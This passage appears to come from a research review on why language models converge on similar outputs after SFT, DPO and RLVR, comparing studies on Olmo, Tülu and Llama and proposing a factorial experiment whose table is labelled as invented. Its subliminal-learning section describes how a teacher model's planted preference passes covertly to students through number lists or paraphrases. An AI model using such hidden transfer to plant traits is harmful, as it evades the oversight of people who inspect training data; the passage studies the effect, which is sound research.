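| Other model before DPO | Match probability before | Match probability after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), same favourite | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), different favourite | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Sharpening therefore affects agreement in the same way as lowering the temperature.

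The result changes if judges favour what is typical in general, not what is typical of the model in training. If q(y) is this common standard, training multiplies each model's probabilities by a power of q, which pulls all models towards the same answers. With q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and a power of 1, the two models with different most likely answers move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to about (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.56, 0.31, 0.13). They now have the same most likely answer, and their match probability rises from 0.34 to 0.48.

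If DPO only sharpens each model's own leanings, the model's favourite ideas should stay the same, and agreement should rise on prompts where two models already shared a favourite and fall on the others. If DPO instead moves models towards a common standard, agreement should rise on most prompts and some favourites should change. The average that Qiu and colleagues report fits either explanation. So do the stable prompt rankings that Fortier and colleagues found, because the rankings don't include which idea was the favourite. Counting the main ideas for each prompt before and after DPO could distinguish the two explanations.

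All of this assumes that preference data favor typical text. Khoriaty and colleagues predicted the drop at DPO on that basis, citing 2025 work by Zhang and others on typicality bias. One way to estimate α is to collect pairs of equally good answers and measure how much more often judges choose the one to which a base model assigns higher probability. The assumption applies less obviously to Olmo 3 Think, because no judge chose between the paired answers in its preference data. A preference for typical text could only come from a difference between the large and small Qwen models that wrote them.

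The same formula suggests why RLVR might reduce variety less. If every correct answer earns the same reward, exp(r(y)/β) is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities don't change and training should remove only errors. In practice, training can still converge on one way of answering correctly. On GSM8K, the Instruct model's average distance fell from 0.141 to 0.078 during reinforcement learning, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

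### Why the studies seem to disagree about DPO

Fortier and colleagues call the effect of DPO modest. For Karouzos and colleagues, it is the stage where the Instruct model collapses, and for Qiu and colleagues it accounts for most of the convergence after SFT. The results are easier to compare if each is written as a percentage fall from the level after SFT:

| Study | What it compares | Temperature and top-p | Fall at DPO |
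|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct with itself | 1.0 and 0.9 | 13% to 15% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Tülu 3 with itself | 1.0 and 0.9 | 32% to 33% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think with itself | 0.6 and 0.95 | 11% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct with itself | 0.6 and 0.95 | 37% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | OLMo 2 with itself | 1.0 and 1.0 | 13% to 15% |
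| Qiu and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct with Tülu 3 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 32% |

The last row measures agreement and the others measure repetition, so it can't contradict them.

Lineage explains some of the remaining spread. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety only a little because SFT had already removed most of it. That can't be the full explanation, since DPO removed a smaller proportion of what was left, 11% compared with 37% for Instruct. They add that DPO has little effect when the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model would write. But Ai2 took Think's pairs from two Qwen models, so the answers in those pairs didn't become more alike when Think became repetitive. The preference data also differed, as Ai2 added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model for Instruct.

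The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Olmo 3 7B Instruct appears in two rows with very different figures, 15% and 37%, although the weights are the same. The 15% is for open-ended prompts, and the 37% is an average over several tasks. News summaries raise that average, with a fall of 66% at DPO. The falls for stories (18%) and general instructions (29%) were much closer to the result on open-ended prompts.

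The stage with the largest measured effect can depend on the metric, even when the responses are the same. For Olmo 3 7B, average cosine similarity rose more at DPO (0.032) than at RLVR (0.009), while self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap in wording, rose more at RLVR (0.045) than at DPO (0.011). In comparisons with a base model, two measures of diversity can even change in opposite directions. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

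Temperature can either hide or exaggerate the effect. Suppose that the first noun decides the metaphor and that DPO squares its probabilities. The table gives the chance that two responses from the same model match:

| Probabilities after SFT | At temperature 1.0 | At temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.38, then 0.50 after DPO | 0.45, then 0.69 after DPO |
| (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.82, then 0.99 after DPO | 0.97, then over 0.99 after DPO |

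Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and found that DPO appeared to greatly reduce variety in the more varied Instruct model but only slightly in the more repetitive Think model. Temperature alone may not explain this difference. Sampling the same checkpoints at 1.0 would show how much of it remains.

Top-p also affects convergence. Fortier and colleagues tested a Llama model after a light round of SFT and found that its most common metaphor made up 30% of responses at a top-p of 1.0, 39% at 0.9 and 48% at 0.7, averaged over five topics.

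### Looking inside a stage

All four studies compare models only at the ends of training stages, so they can't show when during DPO the distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 fell, or whether it dropped below 0.172 and then partly recovered. An early drop would suggest that the models quickly learned a simple feature shared by the preferred answers, while a gradual drop would fit a preference learned slowly over many pairs.

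Some checkpoints for such a study already exist. The OLMo 2 runs with checkpoints saved within each stage would show whether repetition rises early, but studying agreement between models requires a second model with similar checkpoints. Fortier and colleagues also had a series of checkpoints from their light SFT run. They scored the model's quality after each pass through the data but counted metaphors only after the fourteenth. Counting them after every pass would show when the river became the most common metaphor for time.

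Comparing checkpoints from different stages could show which model moved towards the other. A researcher could compare Olmo 3 after DPO with Tülu 3 after SFT, then repeat the comparison with the models swapped. If DPO brings Olmo 3 closer to the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, its own training moved it towards answers that Tülu 3 already gave. If the distance falls only when both models have been through DPO, the stage probably moved both towards answers that neither gave often before.

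## Changing the training data to test a cause

When two models first agree after SFT, that stage may have revealed a preference that both base models already had, amplified a weak one, or created one that neither had. The similarity curve can rise at the same checkpoint in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the training data and see whether the answers change.

### Revealed, amplified or created

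| Change to the SFT data | If SFT reveals the idea | If SFT amplifies it | If SFT creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the answer format with no example of the idea | The idea is as common as before | The idea falls back towards its share in the base model | The idea disappears |
| Add examples of another idea | The old favourite stays | The new idea gains if the base model sometimes used it | The new idea takes over even if the base model never used it |
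| Use the same data on a second base model | Each model keeps its own favourite | The models move closer if both already had the idea | Both models adopt the idea |

Parikh's results for Olmo 3.1 32B contain signs of all three. During SFT, the share of its one-word answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 finished models rose from 23% to 54%, then hardly changed. The base model already ranked that answer first as often as the SFT version did, so much of the rise probably came from learning to answer at all. SFT also amplified that answer, raising its share of the probability among the candidate answers from 44% to 58%.

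SFT may have created Olmo's tendency to choose the word "serendipity". When asked to pick any word, the 105 models choose it 46% of the time. The Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but the SFT version did in 27 of 198. Later training stages cut the share to 7% and then 2%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In the examples that teach the model to use tools, a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. The base model could already have chosen the word occasionally, because a word with a 1% share would be missing from 199 attempts about 14% of the time. Repeating SFT without the 395 examples would directly test whether they caused the tendency.

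Later training can also move a model away from the others. According to Parikh, DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model. The two models' most common answers differ in 40 of 96 categories, and V3.2's are much less typical of the 105 models. Much of the gap comes from V3.2's more varied sampling, since the gap narrows at a temperature of 0. DeepSeek changed several things between the two versions, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

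### Fortier and colleagues' injection experiments

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small collection of instructions and answers. None of these examples contained a request for a metaphor. The researchers added 30 metaphors to this SFT data, all in the form "[topic] is a …". The added metaphors did not use the five topics from the base-model tests or the images the researchers expected for those topics.

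One image still dominated the fine-tuned model's metaphors for four of the five topics, and its metaphors for hope were more varied. The most common images were much the same, though less dominant, when the 30 examples taught a different sentence pattern, "Like [image], [topic] is …". The added examples couldn't have taught the model to compare time to a river, so Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT revealed a preference from pretraining.

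They then made four versions of the same data, each with one added metaphor per topic. The first used the image the model already produced most often, the second and third used its second and sixth most common images, and the fourth used a food, such as a sandwich for time or a cupcake for nostalgia. Each added example used the exact instruction from the test.

With the most common image, the share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%, and the foods never appeared. After 14 passes through data that contained the sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

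Repeating the example changed this result. Five to seven copies were enough for the model to learn the food metaphor for time. Fortier and colleagues still conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. They consider even one copy a generous test, because models converge on many prompts that have no example in the fine-tuning data.

### Does SFT only amplify?

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which an added example multiplies the odds of any idea by roughly the same factor. Averaged over the five topics, one example raised the favourite's share from 39% to 69%, so its odds rose from 0.64 to 2.2, a factor of about 3.5. The table applies this factor to less common ideas.

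| Share before | Share after one example | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 69% | 30 |
| 3% | 9.8% | 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.25 |

The common idea gains far more in percentage points, although training multiplies the odds by the same amount in every row. An idea with a final share of 0.35% would be missing from 100 samples about 70% of the time. If each additional copy also multiplied the odds by 3.5, five copies would raise the rarest idea's share to 34%, and seven would raise it to 87%. This is a rough model, and the food metaphors' true starting shares are unknown, but it reproduces the main results without assuming that SFT can amplify some ideas but can't introduce others.

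The sampling method also makes a small gain in probability hard to detect. Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 excludes the least likely tokens, so "sandwich" could have become many times more likely and still never have appeared. Measuring the word's probability directly before and after SFT would avoid this problem.

Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Their main runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The foods failed to appear in either case, which supports the original finding. The full fine-tuning results also contain something that the conclusion leaves out:

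| Topic and favourite image | Share before | After adding the favourite | After adding a food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |
| Average | 43% | 65% | 26% |

Training on data with one food metaphor per topic reduced the favourite's average share from 43% to 26%, even though the model never repeated the food. The drop was smaller with LoRA, from 39% to 32%. These figures are some evidence that more varied SFT data helps reduce homogeneity, although Fortier and colleagues suggest it may not be a direct solution. Each condition appears to have had a single training run, so the comparison would be worth repeating with several seeds.

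The size of the dataset limits the conclusion. One example in about 1,000 is a larger share than most ideas have in a real SFT set, so a developer is unlikely to add a strange metaphor at that rate by accident. But a teacher model may use the same image in hundreds of answers, and seven copies here made up only 0.7% of the data. Fortier and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only five topics and one base model.

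Another problem is that Claude wrote the added metaphors, and their polished style may prompt Llama to imitate a chatbot, as the assistant opening may in the base-model tests. The sandwich example is also a long and unusual sentence, so it differs from the river example in more than its image. Human-written examples of similar length and style would deal with both problems.

The most important limitation is that the experiments measure how often one model repeats an idea. SFT can also make two models agree more often by amplifying an idea that both already produce. Suppose model A compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in 20%, while model B does the reverse, and their remaining ideas never match. Their answers match 24% of the time. If SFT on one river example multiplies the river's odds by 3.5 in both models, the river's share rises to 84% in A and 47% in B, and their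 answers match 42% of the time.

### What models learn from a shared teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher model from the student's output. Shared runs of words were unreliable for this, but students copied their teacher's preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. Word-overlap scores could therefore miss a teacher's influence on sentence structure.

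Some teachers have obvious stylistic habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) finds numbered "Step" headings in all of the first 200 answers it examines from Llama 3.3 70B, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of the first 200 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Students of one teacher could score as similar because of such habits alone. A researcher can test this by using a customised prompt to suppress the habits during distillation and checking whether the similarity remains.

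Experiments that change only the teacher provide better evidence. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained student models on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. A student's typical reasoning length ended up close to its teacher's, but the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student. If this holds generally, students that share a teacher would become alike in form sooner than in accuracy.

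*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) keeps the content of the training text the same and varies whether the teacher or the student model writes it. Training on the teacher's text gave the student stronger traits, such as concern for animal welfare, than training on its own text with matching content. The experiment used three training seeds, which makes a chance result less likely. Teachers therefore seem to influence students through wording as well as content.

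Using several teachers should reduce this influence, but Jiang and colleagues point out that it helps less if the teachers already give similar answers. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares students trained on data from one to five teachers, with the same total amount of SFT data. After reinforcement learning, every student with several teachers did better on unfamiliar mathematics problems than the student with one. However, the study had only one run per condition, and it measured accuracy, not whether students of the same teachers agree.

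The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 also have different teachers, but Karouzos and colleagues could not isolate the effect of this difference because Instruct starts from the Think SFT weights.

Replacing model-written answers with human ones removes part of the similarity. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that SFT on human-written teaching material lowered the embedding similarity of a model's outputs by 20.6%, but the outputs were still 30.0% more alike than human texts. This may partly be because SFT exaggerated common features of the data. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments on essays but in 41.5% of the fine-tuned model's comments. Even human data can therefore narrow a model's output, and two models trained on the same human answers might exaggerate the same features.

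Evidence on model-written text in pretraining is less direct. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) finds that repeated training on model-written text makes sentence structure less rich in GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models. This loss of variety could make the models more alike, or each model could lose different structures. No published study seems to have pretrained matching models with and without such text and compared how often their answers agree.

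### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can also pass a trait to a student through text unrelated to that trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. A researcher tells the teacher that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out anything except numbers. A student trained on the lists may then name cats as its favourite animal more often.

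Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why this should work best when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and J the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in weights. On unrelated prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap of that change with the teacher's is

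δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different weights, the same change δ would not mean the same thing in it, and the argument fails.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer between models with independent starting weights, where Cloud and colleagues had found none. Tang and colleagues gave the teacher a preference for an animal and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students chose the animal more often than every control did, and how much more often those students chose it than their matched controls.

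| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
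| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smallest of these shares is well above chance, so the effect does not require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker between different models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student got worse at predicting text.

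Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student had written. In this setting, which developers increasingly use, a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The ability to receive it appeared early in pretraining, but Pythia students from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from teachers from late checkpoints. Teachers from step 2,000 could already influence late students. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore underestimate how much a shared teacher would affect the finished base model.

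Tang and colleagues also found an error in the released PolyPythias models. The variants that were meant to differ only in their initial weights did not use different seeds for them, so the researchers trained replacements. They still treat the ordinary replicas as differing in both initial weights and data order.

Other studies cast doubt on how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added weights, and disappears with full fine-tuning. It also depends on the prompt. At one rank, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise finds strong transfer at low ranks and little at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer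 with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so it is possible but may be weak under ordinary training settings.

Training on ordinary prose can also transfer a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces this kind of transfer with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) summarises work by Draganov and colleagues showing that text can also transfer biases between model families.

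These experiments deliberately give the teacher a strong preference, so they provide little evidence about how much teachers pass on by accident. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring convergence. It trains students on numerical labels from an unrelated task and compares their wording with the teacher's. The biased teacher's students matched its wording more closely than the control students did on 168 examples and less closely on 71, with 95 ties. The teacher and students started from the same model, which makes transfer more likely.

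Removing a teacher's most common phrases or topics from the SFT data may not remove all of its influence. In studies of convergence, comparing students of different teachers is therefore a safer test than filtering one teacher's answers.

### Crossing pretraining data with teachers

An experiment has to vary both pretraining data and teachers to separate their effects. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) set a precedent in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. They then tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after a question that mentions a high number. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

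That result favours pretraining as the main cause, but it concerns biases, not open-ended answers. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as pretraining data, and models fine-tuned from the same base start from identical weights. A test of convergence should compare base models with the same design but different seeds, so that neither differences in design nor shared weights are mistaken for an effect of the pretraining data.

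The 1-billion-parameter DataDecide models suit this test because each corpus has three complete runs. A researcher could take all three runs for two corpora with little text in common, preferably filtering out pages that both contain. Two teacher models from unrelated families would answer the same SFT prompts, with limits on length and layout. The researcher would then fine-tune each of the six base models separately on each teacher's answers, producing 12 fine-tuned models.

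These form 66 pairs. Six of them join two versions of the same base model and should be left out. The other 60 fall into four groups:

| Pretraining data | SFT teacher | Pairs | Invented excess similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | 18 | 0.10 |
| Same | Different | 12 | 0.14 |
| Different | Same | 18 | 0.22 |
| Same | Same | 12 | 0.27 |

The last column contains invented results, with similarity measured above a same-prompt baseline. Sharing pretraining data adds 0.04 when the teachers differ and 0.05 when they are the same, so its average effect is

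[(0.14 − 0.10) + (0.27 − 0.22)] / 2 = 0.045.

The average effect of sharing a teacher is

[(0.22 − 0.10) + (0.27 − 0.14)] / 2 = 0.125.

The interaction is the extra similarity from sharing both, beyond the sum of the two separate effects:

0.27 − 0.22 − 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.01.

With these numbers, changing the teacher has almost three times the effect of changing the pretraining data, and the combined effect is close to the sum of the two. If each group's average had an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error would be 0.01 for each of the two average effects and 0.02 for the interaction. Both effects would be clear, but the interaction could easily be zero. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the groups share base models, so the researcher should estimate them by resampling base models together with both of their fine-tuned versions.

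An excess of 0.10 remains even when two models share neither pretraining data nor a teacher. It could come from ideas that are common in all human writing, from text that appears in both corpora, or from the design, tokeniser and SFT prompts that all 12 models share. The baseline may also be too low. The two teachers may also already agree with each other, in which case 0.125 measures only the effect of having the same teacher and understates the total effect of learning from language models. Adding a third set of SFT answers, written by many different people, would help test this. If the excess between models trained on different people's answers fell to 0.04, up to 0.06 of the original 0.10 would be due to agreement between the teachers.

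The researcher should test the base models too, in a format that gets comparable answers. If students of the same teacher converge on an idea that was already common in both base models, SFT may only have revealed it. If they converge on the teacher's most common idea and it was rare in both base models, SFT amplified or created it. Planting a rare image in one teacher's answers would make the effect of SFT easier to trace. The researcher should also record how often each model repeats itself.

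The experiment needs little computing if the base models already exist. Each of Fortier and colleagues' LoRA runs took about three hours on one A6000 graphics card, for a model eight times as large. Twelve such runs would take 36 hours, or 108 with three fine-tuning seeds per combination. Twelve models giving 50 answers to each of 100 prompts produce 60,000 responses, which an embedding model can process with little computing. Human coding of the main ideas, even for a sample, could easily cost more than the computing.

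Pretraining six new 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each would take about 2,500 hours on one graphics card. By the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), each model needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 420 hours at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This might be worthwhile for studying the effect of model-written text in pretraining, because the researcher could train on two versions of one corpus that differ only in whether they include that text.
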